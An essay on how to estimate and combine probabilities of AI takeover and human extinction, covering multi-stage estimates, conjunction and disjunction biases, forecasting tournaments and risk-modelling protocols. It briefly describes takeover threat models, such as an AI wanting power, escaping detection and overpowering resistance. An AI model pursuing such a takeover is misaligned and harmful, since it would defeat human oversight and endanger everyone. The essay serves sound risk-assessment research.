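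Harms would prefer just two stages, whether people build superintelligence and whether it turns out fine if they do. Bentham's Bulldog's numbers imply a 2.9% chance of disaster if people build it. Harms thinks anyone who puts that chance below 5% is overconfident or uninformed. With two stages, forecasters are no longer tempted to choose a moderate number five times, though they could still badly misjudge the chance of disaster if superintelligence is built.

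### Measured evidence

The organizers asked each superforecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's argument whether the product of their answers differed much from the probability they would have given to the whole argument, and in which direction. The fivefold gap between the group's two figures is in the direction the theory predicts. But the organizers warned in the question that forecasters might condition too little or avoid extreme probabilities. Both examples suggest that the product is too low, so the wording may have encouraged people to raise their direct estimates.

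Even without such a warning, a gap between the two answers would show only that people are inconsistent, not which answer is closer to the truth. Checking that requires events that have happened often enough to count, so engineering is a useful comparison.

The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 traced the combinations of failures that could melt a reactor's core and put the chance at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Four years later, after roughly 500 reactor-years of US commercial operation, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island. At the study's rate, the chance of a core melting in that many reactor-years was about 2.5%. One such event is only weak evidence that the estimate was too low. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami knocked out the backup power for several reactors at once, and three cores melted.

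If two backup generators each fail in one emergency in 100, independently, both fail in one in 10,000. But if one emergency in 1,000 is a flood that disables both, they both fail about eleven times as often. An analyst who leaves out the flood overlooks a way for both to fail, and also overlooks that one generator's failure is evidence that the other has failed.

The Space Shuttle provides a larger number of trials. NASA managers had put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while some of the agency's engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68. The managers' estimate was too low by a factor of more than a thousand, but they didn't reach it by carefully multiplying stages, so the error reflects institutional optimism more than the method. Engineers also add up many routes to failure, whereas Carlsmith follows one, so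 these cases are better evidence that analysts overlook common causes than that his 5% is too low by any particular amount.

### Why borrowing makes it worse

Someone who estimates every stage can at least try to imagine that the earlier stages have happened when estimating the later ones. When a second person supplies the later estimate, they never conditioned it on the first person's earlier stages or on the first person's reasons for expecting them.

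The risk of underestimating is greatest when the fatality estimate comes from someone who thinks takeover very unlikely. Suppose Nils gives a 2% chance to a pessimistic view of AI, in which takeover is 90% likely and would have an 80% chance of killing everyone. He gives the other 98% to an optimistic view, in which takeover is 1% likely and would have a 10% chance of killing everyone. His overall chance of takeover is 2.8%. If a takeover happened, he should conclude that the pessimistic view was probably right, so his estimate of the chance that a takeover kills everyone should be 55%. If he instead averages the two fatality rates using his original 2% and 98%, he gets 11%.

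Nils would hardly notice the mistake in his own forecast, because it lowers his estimate for a fatal takeover from 1.5% to 0.3%, and both numbers look small. But suppose Mona, who thinks takeover is 50% likely, multiplies that by his 11%. She gets about 6% instead of the 28% she would get from his correctly updated 55%, so the mistake lowers her estimate by 22 percentage points, compared with about one for his.

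Even the 55% might not be the right figure for Mona, because she probably gives the frightening picture more weight than Nils does, just as Ana gave the hard world more weight than Ben did.

The forum exchange is less exposed to this problem. Greenblatt thinks a takeover by 2040 is 35% to 40% likely, so when he estimated how many people would die in one, he didn't have to imagine a world he considered almost impossible.

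## Evidence that multi-stage estimates come out too high

Psychologists have also documented the opposite error to the multiple-stage fallacy, in which people overestimate the chance that several things will all happen, especially when one of them seems to explain another. But most of the experiments asked people to judge the whole outcome directly, so they don't show that multiplying estimates for each stage gives too high a result. The product can be too high only if at least one of the stage estimates is too high.

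### Scenarios that seem likelier than their parts

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda to 142 students. She was 31, outspoken and very bright, and had been deeply concerned with social justice at college. 85% of the students thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

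Experts make this error too. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 hospital doctors to rank symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them. On average, 91% of the doctors ranked a rare symptom combined with a common one above the rare symptom alone.

The experiment closest to AI forecasting took place at a 1982 forecasting congress in Istanbul, with 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The typical estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension and invasion together. Adding the invasion more than tripled the estimate, although an extra condition cannot make an outcome more likely.

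Tversky and Kahneman suspect that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are to happen, and that the higher conditional probability pulls up their estimate for both. This could easily happen with estimates of AI risk. Someone who thinks an AI takeover has a 5% chance of happening, and that a takeover would have a 60% chance of killing everyone, should put the chance of both at 3%. If they have the 60% in mind, they might say 10%. Multiplying the two numbers avoids this particular mistake.

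How often people commit the fallacy depends on the wording, though. In one version of a question about a health survey, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When students instead estimated how many of 100 men fell into each group, 25% made the error, and only 11% did when they first estimated the number of men over 55 as well. Tversky and Kahneman think that counting individual men makes it easier to see that one group is part of the other. They also point out that they designed their problems to provoke the error, so their results don't show how common it is elsewhere.

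### Direct estimates compared with products

The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel tested longer chains in *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973). People chose between a gamble on one event and a gamble on a series of events. Their choices suggested that their estimates for the series were too close to the probability of its individual events. This makes people overestimate the chance that every event in a series happens and underestimate the chance that at least one does.

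For example, seven independent events with a 90% chance each all happen 48% of the time. If each event has a 10% chance instead, at least one of the seven happens 52% of the time. Someone whose estimates stay close to 90% and 10% will bet on the first outcome, although the second is slightly more likely.

Later experiments found the same tendency with other materials. In *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, Beyth-Marom varied whether the events were repeated or unique and whether one caused another. People seemed to use different strategies in different situations, but all the strategies led to overestimates. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) found that people still overestimated after gaining more experience with the individual events, but did so less when given a memory aid that showed the individual probabilities.

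Tversky and Kahneman cite several earlier studies in which people's direct estimates of the chance that two events would both happen were generally higher than the product of their own estimates for each event. The same tendency could explain why the superforecasters' direct estimate for Carlsmith's argument was five times the product of their answers. If so, the direct estimate is too high, rather than the product too low.

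These experiments therefore mostly support multiplying. They count against a product when one of its factors is itself a direct estimate of a long series of events. The probability of takeover in a two-factor calculation is usually such an estimate, because an AI system would have to become capable enough, want power, escape detection and defeat any resistance. Shlegeris gave his 35% without breaking it down.

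### Listing the parts

People's estimates also depend on which possibilities they are shown. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment the same researchers published in 1978. They showed people a fault tree, a diagram of the ways something can go wrong, for a car that fails to start. Some people saw all six main causes and others saw only three, but both versions included "all other problems". If the second group had noticed the missing causes, they would have added those causes' share of the failures to "all other problems".

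| Who saw the shortened tree | Causes left out | Share that "all other problems" should have had | Share it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Car mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience but still allowed for only about half of what was missing. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail to start.

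*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for this: people can't easily think of the missing causes, the categories are ambiguous, or people find the diagram credible. The last would make the error partly reasonable, because whoever draws a fault tree usually includes the main faults. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully.

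Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) generalizes from such results, proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Listing the parts of an event raises the probability people give it, and listing the parts of the alternative lowers it. For instance, people think a death is more likely to be from "heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" than from "natural causes", although the two phrases cover the same deaths.

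An essay that describes six ways for AI to take over and dismisses every other future as "we muddle through" should therefore raise readers' estimates of the risk, while one that lists six ways to stop a takeover should lower them. Bentham's Bulldog listed five things that could prevent disaster, and Harms listed five things that must go right in a shutdown, so this effect would move their readers' estimates in opposite directions.

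Tversky and Koehler found the effect weaker when people judged frequencies. In *Fault Trees*, the original account of the car experiment, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found that adding detail to the tree had only small effects. Steven Sloman and colleagues reported in 2004 that listing unusual examples can even lower an estimate. So a list of takeover methods that starts with nanobots might make a skeptical reader less worried.

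### The reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy

The multiple-stage fallacy has a mirror image. Someone can list many separate routes to a disaster, give each a modest probability, and conclude that the disaster is likely. If there are n independent routes and each has probability p, the chance that at least one of them leads to disaster is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Ten routes with a 5% chance each give a total chance of 40%. If each route really has a 0.5% chance, the total is about 5%, an eighth as much. Many people would consider both 5% and 0.5% small, and few have an intuition for the difference when the event has never happened.

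This is the multiple-stage fallacy applied to survival. Humanity has to avoid all ten routes to survive, and someone who gives each a 95% chance of being avoided, when the right number is 99.5%, will greatly underestimate the chance of survival. Soares's suggestion to split survival into stages could lead to the same error.

Treating linked routes as independent makes the total higher still. According to Hadshar, teams in the 2022 forecasting tournament named nanobots, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains and novel technologies as ways for AI to cause a catastrophe. All five require an AI that is able and willing to do it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that such an AI exists, and that each method would then have an independent 40% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

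0.05 × (1 − 0.60^5) = 4.6%.

Each of the five methods has a 2% chance on its own, and treating those chances as independent gives a total of 9.6%. But the total can't be above 5%, the chance of a hostile AI, because none of the methods matters without one.

People rarely write this calculation down for AI. More often they say that things could go wrong in many ways and leave the reader to imagine the total, which makes the error harder to find than a wrong number in Carlsmith's table.

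### Small probabilities and answer scales

People are bad at estimating rare events. Slovic and colleagues told people how many Americans die in motor vehicle accidents each year and asked them to estimate the deaths from 40 other causes. People generally overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. Their average estimate was 183 deaths a year for botulism, when the true number was about two, and about 24,000 for heart disease, when it was about 738,000.

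If forecasters treat the stages of an argument like this, they will overstate the probabilities of unlikely stages and understate those of likely ones. Overstating a low probability can change the result far more, in relative terms, than understating a high one. Someone who believes that a stage has a 0.01% chance but reports 1%, perhaps because that is the lowest number that seems reasonable or that a survey offers, multiplies the result by 100, whereas reporting 99% instead of 99.99% lowers it by only about 1%.

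David Thorstad's answers to Carlsmith's six stages included 0.1% for the third and 0.5% for the fifth. If the form had accepted nothing below 1%, the product of his six answers would have been twenty times higher, but still only 0.0004%, which would hardly have changed the reviewers' average. A minimum answer raises the average much more if many people's estimates fall below it. Suppose 90 of 100 respondents believe a risk is 0.01% and the other ten believe it is 20%. The average is 2.0%, but it becomes 2.9% if the 90 report 1% instead.

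The form of a question can also change estimates of how deadly something is. Slovic and colleagues report an experiment in which four groups answered different questions about the same illnesses and accidents. The researchers converted all the answers into deaths per 100,000 people affected:

| Question | Influenza | Heart attacks | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of every 100,000 people affected, how many die? | 393 | 13,011 | 10,889 |
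| This many people were affected. How many died? | 6 | 3,666 | 10,475 |
| For each person who died, how many survived? | 26 | 131 | 160 |
| This many people died. How many survived? | 511 | 27,477 | 21,749 |
| **Actual deaths per 100,000** | 1 | 16,250 | 37,500 |

Each of these is a probability of death given some event, like the second factor in a takeover calculation. For heart attacks, the highest answer is about 210 times the lowest. The format probably matters less for probabilities near a half, because few people would mistake one survivor per death for several hundred. It could matter a lot for estimates from people who think a takeover would kill hardly anyone.

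The tournament's organizers found an even larger effect for extinction. When they asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was 1 in 30 million, which is 1.5 million times lower. The second version changed the format and added examples, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. It also doesn't show which answer is better. People who gave percentages may think of 5% as "very unlikely", and the examples may have suggested that a tiny number was expected.

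### Who gives an estimate

Few people estimate how many would die in an AI takeover unless they think one could happen. Skeptics often give no number. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, for example, has said AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity, without giving a probability. Published fatality estimates therefore come mostly from people worried about takeover.

How much this distorts a product depends on where the takeover estimate comes from. Suppose that 20 of 100 researchers give takeover a 40% chance and think it would kill everyone 60% of the time, while the other 80 give it 2% and think it would kill everyone 30% of the time. Only the first 20 publish their estimates. Their two numbers multiply to 24%, but the average joint probability among all 100 researchers is 5.3%. A reader who multiplies the published 60% by the average takeover estimate of all 100 researchers,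 which is 9.6%, gets 5.8%, close to the correct average. This works because the 20 worried researchers contribute 8 of the 9.6 percentage points, so their fatality estimate should get most of the weight. The error is proportionally larger for a skeptic who multiplies their own 2% by the published 60%, which gives 1.2%, twice the 0.6% they would get using their own fatality estimate.

Selection could also make fatality estimates too low. Greenblatt and MacAskill have both thought about why AIs might keep people alive, and both put the chance of extinction given disempowerment at around a quarter or less. Someone who has never considered the question might assume that a takeover means extermination.

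Surveys include people who haven't volunteered an estimate, and respondents' answers vary widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports the answers of 1,321 AI researchers who gave a probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% ran from 3.5% to 15.8%.

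The models' agreement is not evidence that 10% is right. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating their training data, including published polls of experts, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. A reader who adds the models' 10% to a list of human estimates may count some people's estimates twice.

### The tournament's extinction forecasts

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the 29 AI experts who answered and 0.38% among the 88 superforecasters. Someone who thinks worried people's estimates are too high can cite the superforecasters' median.

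These medians conceal a huge spread. The highest superforecaster's estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero, and some answered exactly zero. The estimates also rise sharply if people assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. Hadshar gives the medians of those who answered a follow-up survey:

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
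| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The experts' median is about nine times the superforecasters' in the first row and a little over twice theirs in the last. So part of the disagreement seems to be about when AI becomes dangerous. But the follow-up questions covered extinction from any cause, which makes the rows hard to compare exactly.

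Nobody could score forecasts for 2100 in time to pay the winners, so the organizers rewarded participants for predicting what others would say. The fifth of participants who were best at this gave lower risks, with medians of 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among experts. This is good evidence for low estimates only if skill at predicting other people's opinions carries over to forecasting the distant future. The expert group also had only five people, and superforecasters did better than experts mainly by predicting other superforecasters, many of whom had discussed forecasts with each other for years.

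Karger and colleagues found another possible sign of exaggeration. People who strongly believed in AI risk made unusually extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how much risk other participants saw. Karger and colleagues think this pattern fits people who look for confirmation of their beliefs when events are unlikely to embarrass them. But it also fits people who sincerely think that AI will be safe until it surpasses humans and very dangerous afterwards, and overestimating other people's worry doesn't show that one's own forecast is wrong.

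Some participants thought the tournament hadn't tested the arguments properly. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more concerned about AI, who noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, though McCluskey met only a small fraction of the 169 participants. The discussion was spread too thinly across 59 questions to reach the main disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would become superhuman. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype, and McCluskey couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why it might not be. If this was typical, the superforecasters' median was low partly because they never examined some of the arguments. When the organizers went back to a few forecasters in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most didn't want to change their answers.

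Some early results favored the experts. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, but according to a 2023 leak, training GPT-4 cost $63 million. When the Forecasting Research Institute later scored the short-range forecasts, it found no meaningful relationship between experts' accuracy and their long-term estimates of risk. Worried and skeptical participants had made very similar short-range predictions. Among members of the public, those whose short-range forecasts were more accurate tended to give lower risk estimates, but people who pay little attention to a question may be both less accurate and more likely to give a round number like 5%.

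### Why the direction of error for takeover stays open

A takeover could happen by several routes, each a chain of events. Bar-Hillel's finding implies that people overestimate the chance of each chain and underestimate the chance that at least one of them succeeds. Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found in two studies that people very often judge "A or B" less likely than one of the two alone. They think people average the two probabilities instead of combining them.

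Suppose there are four independent routes to takeover, and each requires three steps with a 50% chance each. Each route then has a 12.5% chance of succeeding, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 41%. Olga puts each route at 30% because she stays too close to the 50% for a single step. Averaging her estimates for the four routes gives a 30% chance of takeover, which is too low, while combining these same estimates correctly gives 76%, which is far too high.

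The psychologists could identify errors because they knew the right answer, from logic for Linda and from death statistics for botulism. For takeover, a reader can check whether someone's 35% agrees with their estimates for each route. If it doesn't, at least one of the numbers has to change, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

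## Better ways to combine estimates from several people

Anyone who can reach the estimators can avoid most of these errors by asking them a few more questions. Shlegeris and Greenblatt both replied to Grilo in the same thread, so another question or two might have settled what their estimates imply together.

### A procedure for two estimates

Suppose one forecaster has published a probability of takeover, and another has published a probability of death given takeover. A reader who wants to combine them could proceed as follows:

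1. Write out both events in full, including who takes power, how they get it, what counts as a death and how many people have to die.
2. Match the dates and conditions. The fatality estimate has to begin with the same takeover that the takeover estimate describes, and the chance that somebody builds advanced AI should enter the calculation only once.
3. Ask the takeover forecaster for their own probability of death given takeover. If they don't have one, show them the borrowed figure and ask whether they accept it.
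4. Ask the fatality forecaster for their own probability of takeover.
5. Ask both for a direct estimate of the chance that a takeover happens and is fatal, before showing them any product.
6. Report each person's product beside that person's direct estimate, with a range for each.

The third step matters most, because if the takeover forecaster gives their own conditional probability, there is no need to borrow one from someone else. The fourth shows whether the fatality forecaster thinks takeover is realistic or, like Nils, had to imagine a world they hardly believe in. People need to give their direct estimate before they see the product, because otherwise they may just repeat it.

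To get a range, a reader can ask for the lowest and highest plausible value of each factor, then multiply the two low values together and the two high values together. This gives the widest possible range, which is too wide if a forecaster who is wrong about takeover is no more likely to be wrong in the same direction about deaths.

### What a gap can reveal

Suppose Petra puts the chance of an AI takeover at 40% and, when asked directly, puts the chance of a fatal takeover at 20%. Quinn thinks a takeover would have a 25% chance of being fatal. Multiplying Petra's 40% by Quinn's 25% gives 10%, half of Petra's direct estimate.

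Petra's own numbers imply that a takeover would be fatal 50% of the time (20 / 40). If she confirms this, her beliefs are consistent and the gap comes entirely from her disagreement with Quinn. But if she accepts Quinn's 25%, she has contradicted herself and has to change at least one number, though the gap doesn't show which. A vivid scenario may have pushed her direct estimate up, or she may have accepted the 25% without really imagining that a takeover had happened.

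The absence of a gap doesn't prove the estimates are accurate either. If Petra had given 10% directly, she might just have done the multiplication in her head.

If the direct estimate instead covers extinction from every cause, it can be higher than the product without contradiction, since people could die out in other ways, but it can't be lower. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, built this check into a survey for the Forecasting Research Institute. Forecasters gave the chance of some event, the chance that AI causes extinction if that event happens, and the overall chance that AI causes extinction. If the product of the first two was higher than the third, the survey prompted them to revise their answers, and the researchers contacted anyone whose answers were still inconsistent at the end.

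### The forum estimates again

For Shlegeris and Greenblatt, the full event is that misaligned AIs seize effectively all power within ten years, and that every human is dead within 300 years of the takeover because of it. They use Greenblatt's definition of death and don't count humans who knowingly choose to die out. If we live in a simulation, the figures in Redwood Research's essay describe what would happen if the simulation carried on faithfully.

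Greenblatt has already given his own takeover estimate, but neither of them has published a direct estimate of the joint event, and Shlegeris hasn't said whether he accepts the 25%. What a reader can conclude about Shlegeris's beliefs therefore depends on what they are willing to assume:

| What the reader knows or assumes | Chance Shlegeris gives to a takeover within ten years that leads to extinction |
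|---|---|
| Only his 35% for takeover | 0% to 35% |
| He thinks 10% to 50% of takeovers would cause extinction | 3.5% to 17.5% |
| He accepts Greenblatt's 25% | about 9% |

The first row follows from logic alone, since a fatal takeover can't be more likely than a takeover. The last row supports the claim that if Shlegeris accepts Greenblatt's figure, he gives roughly a 9% chance to an AI takeover within the next ten years that leads to human extinction within 300 years of the takeover. The claim needs the "if" because his acceptance of the figure is a guess, and it needs the 300 years because readers could otherwise take it as a forecast of extinction in the coming decade.

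Even if the 9% were exact, it would barely narrow down the probability of extinction from all causes. Logically, the 65% of futures without a takeover could all end in extinction, so the total could be anywhere from 9% to 74%. Shlegeris clearly doesn't expect the high end, but only his other beliefs rule it out. An answer to Grilo's original question would have helped. If Shlegeris had put extinction within ten years at 5%, for example, he couldn't consistently have given more than 5% to extinction through takeover in that period.

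### How analysts combine many factors

Researchers who model AI-assisted cyberattacks have to combine far more than two numbers. In December 2025, a team led by the organization SaferAI published a method for doing so. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, explain the approach, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. For each kind,

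expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

The chance of success is itself a product, because an attacker has to get into a network, move through it, encrypt the files and so on.

A panel of human experts worked on one of the nine models, in which criminals attack small companies with ransomware. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The panel followed a protocol called IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate:

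1. Each expert makes estimates alone and writes down the reasons.
2. The experts discuss their answers in a workshop, which superforecasters run.
3. Each expert makes a second set of estimates alone.
4. The researchers combine the second set.

For each estimate, an expert gives four numbers: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the truth lies between those two values. Letting experts choose their own confidence level is meant to reduce overconfidence.

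The researchers expect collecting the estimates to take weeks or months. For the ransomware model, each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI ability, give a range and reasons for each of the 50 estimates, and then go through them all again. To reduce the number of estimates, the researchers don't ask about steps that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time without AI.

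The same experts estimate all the factors, partly because thinking about one helps with the others. They judge each step of an attack assuming that the previous step succeeded. This is enough for the chain rule if an attacker can reach a step only by succeeding at all the earlier ones.

To combine the answers, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and calculates the resulting damage. It repeats this many times. Bates mixed answers from different respondents, but this method never multiplies one expert's chance of success by another expert's damage estimate. The spread of the results reflects both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement between experts.

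Drawing from whole ranges has another advantage. When people give a best guess, they tend to report the value they think most likely, which can be well below the average. For quantities such as damage, the researchers use a distribution with the average

(a + 4m + b) / 6,

where a is the lowest value, m the most likely and b the highest. If an attack most likely costs $1 million but could cost anywhere from $0.2 million to $8 million, the average is about $2 million. Multiplying best guesses would miss half of the expected damage from this factor alone.

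The method still leaves out some links between factors. Murray and colleagues point out that more criminals would probably attack if attacks were more likely to succeed, but their model doesn't include this. Suppose AI is equally likely to help attackers a little or a lot. If it helps a little, 100 attackers make one attempt each and 10% succeed. If it helps a lot, 300 attackers make one attempt each and 30% succeed. The expected number of successes is (10 + 90) / 2, or 50, but multiplying the average number of attackers by the average success rate gives 200 × 20%, or 40. This is the same covariance problem, but within a single expert's beliefs. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) says that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

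Experts can still answer carelessly under a careful protocol. One expert on the panel gave a value that was a third of the starting value for a world without AI, apparently without noticing. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. For the other eight kinds of attack, the researchers had a language model play five different experts. On the ransomware model, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates for quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by up to 70%. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

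### What carries over to takeover

Most of the protocol would work for AI takeover. A panel could discuss what the words mean, estimate both factors and give ranges, and a computer could sample one person at a time. But takeover lacks data like the incident reports and past attack rates that the cyber models start from, which experts can check estimates against. Murray and colleagues tested this kind of checking by sending one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had secretly falsified along with the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three. Someone reviewing estimates of how many people would die in a takeover would have no past takeovers to compare them with, and might well miss a false number that came with a plausible reason.

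*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) recommends using broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities when data are this scarce. This would remove the false precision of 8.75%, but a small change in one estimate could move the result into a different band. With bands of 1% to 10% and 10% to 100%, Shlegeris's joint probability falls in the lower band if he accepts Greenblatt's 25%, and in the upper one if he would say 30%.

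Other researchers favor Bayesian networks, diagrams that record which factors affect which others and how strongly. The cyber models use them, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes them for deciding when AI-enabled cyber risk becomes intolerable. A network for takeover could include the AI's impatience or its concern for people as a separate factor, with arrows to both takeover and deaths. Forecasters would then have to state the link between takeover and deaths, which simple multiplication hides.

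### When splitting a question helps

Splitting a question is worthwhile if people know the parts much better than the whole. Suppose someone's direct estimate of a quantity is typically wrong by a factor of ten, and their estimate of each part is typically wrong by a factor of three. If the errors are unrelated, some of them cancel, and the product of n parts is typically wrong by a factor of

3^√n.

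If each part is typically off by a factor of three and the errors are independent, multiplying two parts gives a typical error of a factor of about 4.7, which is better than the direct estimate. With six parts, the factor is about 15, which is worse than the direct estimate. If all the errors go in the same direction, none of them cancel, and the result is off by a factor of nine with two parts and 729 with six.

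Splitting an estimate helps less when the probability is near the middle of the scale. A direct estimate of 35% could be far too high, but it can't be too low by more than a factor of three, because the true probability can't exceed 100%.

Murray and colleagues describe a similar trade-off. Smaller questions are easier to answer and show which step an AI would help with most. But a specialist can judge whether a state's hackers would get into a network from a general sense of how often they do, and breaking the question into particular methods will leave some methods out. Experts may also picture different mechanisms for the same small step, and then their combined answers don't describe any coherent scenario. Multiplying estimates from different people has this weakness even with only two steps.

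They have several rules for deciding where to stop:

- Split a step until an expert can estimate it.
- Leave out steps that the attack could succeed without.
- Leave out steps that could fail only for reasons an earlier step already covers.
- Keep a step whole if there are data on how often it succeeds.

The rule against counting the same reason for failure twice supports Harms's proposal to merge two of Bentham's Bulldog's safeguards. The rule against including unnecessary steps is a reason to leave out any of Carlsmith's stages that a catastrophe could skip.

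People tend to overestimate the probability of a whole series of events, which is a reason to split the estimate at least once. Splitting it between takeover and deaths is natural because the two call for different knowledge. Neither reason supports splitting further unless forecasters know something about the smaller steps that they can't use when judging the larger ones.

### Asking what would change people's minds

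Two people can give the same probability for different reasons, and a conditional tree can show those reasons. The tree starts with a final outcome, such as human extinction from AI by 2100, and works back to earlier events that would make a person consider the outcome more or less likely. An event is informative for someone if it has a fair chance of happening and would change their estimate considerably.

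McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and turned their suggestions into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then rated a selection of these, along with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Among questions that will be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For 2050 to 2070 they were eleven times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

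Eight people is a very small sample, and all of them were skeptical of AI risk. The study measured how much they expected to change their minds, which doesn't show that the questions make forecasts more accurate. After 2030, researchers can start to check whether people update as they said they would.

One of the most informative events was AI systems shutting a substantial number of people out of their bank accounts, elections, housing or jobs by 2030. On average, the superforecasters said this would make extinction about 13 times as likely, and a separate group of concerned experts said 1.9 times. The superforecasters' average estimate of extinction risk started at 0.25% and the experts' at about 17%, so the experts would still be far more worried after such an event.

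The study also multiplies estimates from different people. Each expert had answered only some of the questions, so for one diagram the researchers multiplied the whole group's average risk of 17% by the average update from those who had answered each question. For the shutout, that means multiplying 17% by 1.9, which gives about 32%. The researchers warn in a footnote that such averages can be quite different from the individual answers. For example, an expert who already puts extinction at 60% can't multiply that by 1.9, because the result would be 114%.

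Shlegeris and Greenblatt could use the method to find out whether they have the same kind of takeover in mind. Each would name a few events that could happen by 2030 and say how they would change both of his estimates. If a large but failed takeover attempt would make Shlegeris think takeover much more likely and Greenblatt think it much less deadly, multiplying the 35% by the 25% would combine estimates about different kinds of takeover.

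The list of events would have to be short. Four yes-or-no events can combine in 16 ways, and McCaslin and colleagues found estimating all 16 so laborious that they asked only the superforecasters to do it.

### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Better methods can't help much if the estimates contain no information. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't rely on any forecast of existential risk from AI. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways. One is to count similar past events, but nothing in the past is similar enough. Another is to derive the number from a reliable theory, as astronomers can for asteroid impacts, but no such theory exists for AI. The last is to ask the skeptic to trust the forecaster's judgment,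 but forecasters' estimates of AI risk differ by orders of magnitude.

A good track record on other questions doesn't solve this, in their view, because it can't show whether someone exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred, and only slightly. If the minimum is ε, the number of forecasts needed to tell them apart grows as 1/ε⁴ under one common scoring rule and as 1/ε⁶ under another. For a minimum of 1%, that is around a hundred million forecasts under the first rule and a trillion under the second.

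This argument is strong when the dispute is between 1% and one in a million, but it has less force against 35% or 25%. A hundred forecasts would be enough to show that a forecaster who says 35% about events that happen 5% of the time is overestimating. The 35% and 25% estimates are hard to check because there aren't a hundred comparable AI takeovers to forecast.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a state can't legitimately restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who wants to restrict AI development has to justify the probability behind the proposal. They favor policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or, as they also claim, that restrictions would increase the risk. The reader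 added that policies should also work well if the risk is high.

Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, makes a more general case for forecasts in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He says people who debate AI policy already rely on unstated forecasts, since they assume the risk is large enough to matter. Written numbers give others something specific to disagree with, and repeated surveys can show how opinions change, as surveys of expected inflation have done for decades. But he concedes that policymakers find it hard to act on a "black box number" and would rather have analysts explain the mechanisms. He also says researchers don't yet know how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events.

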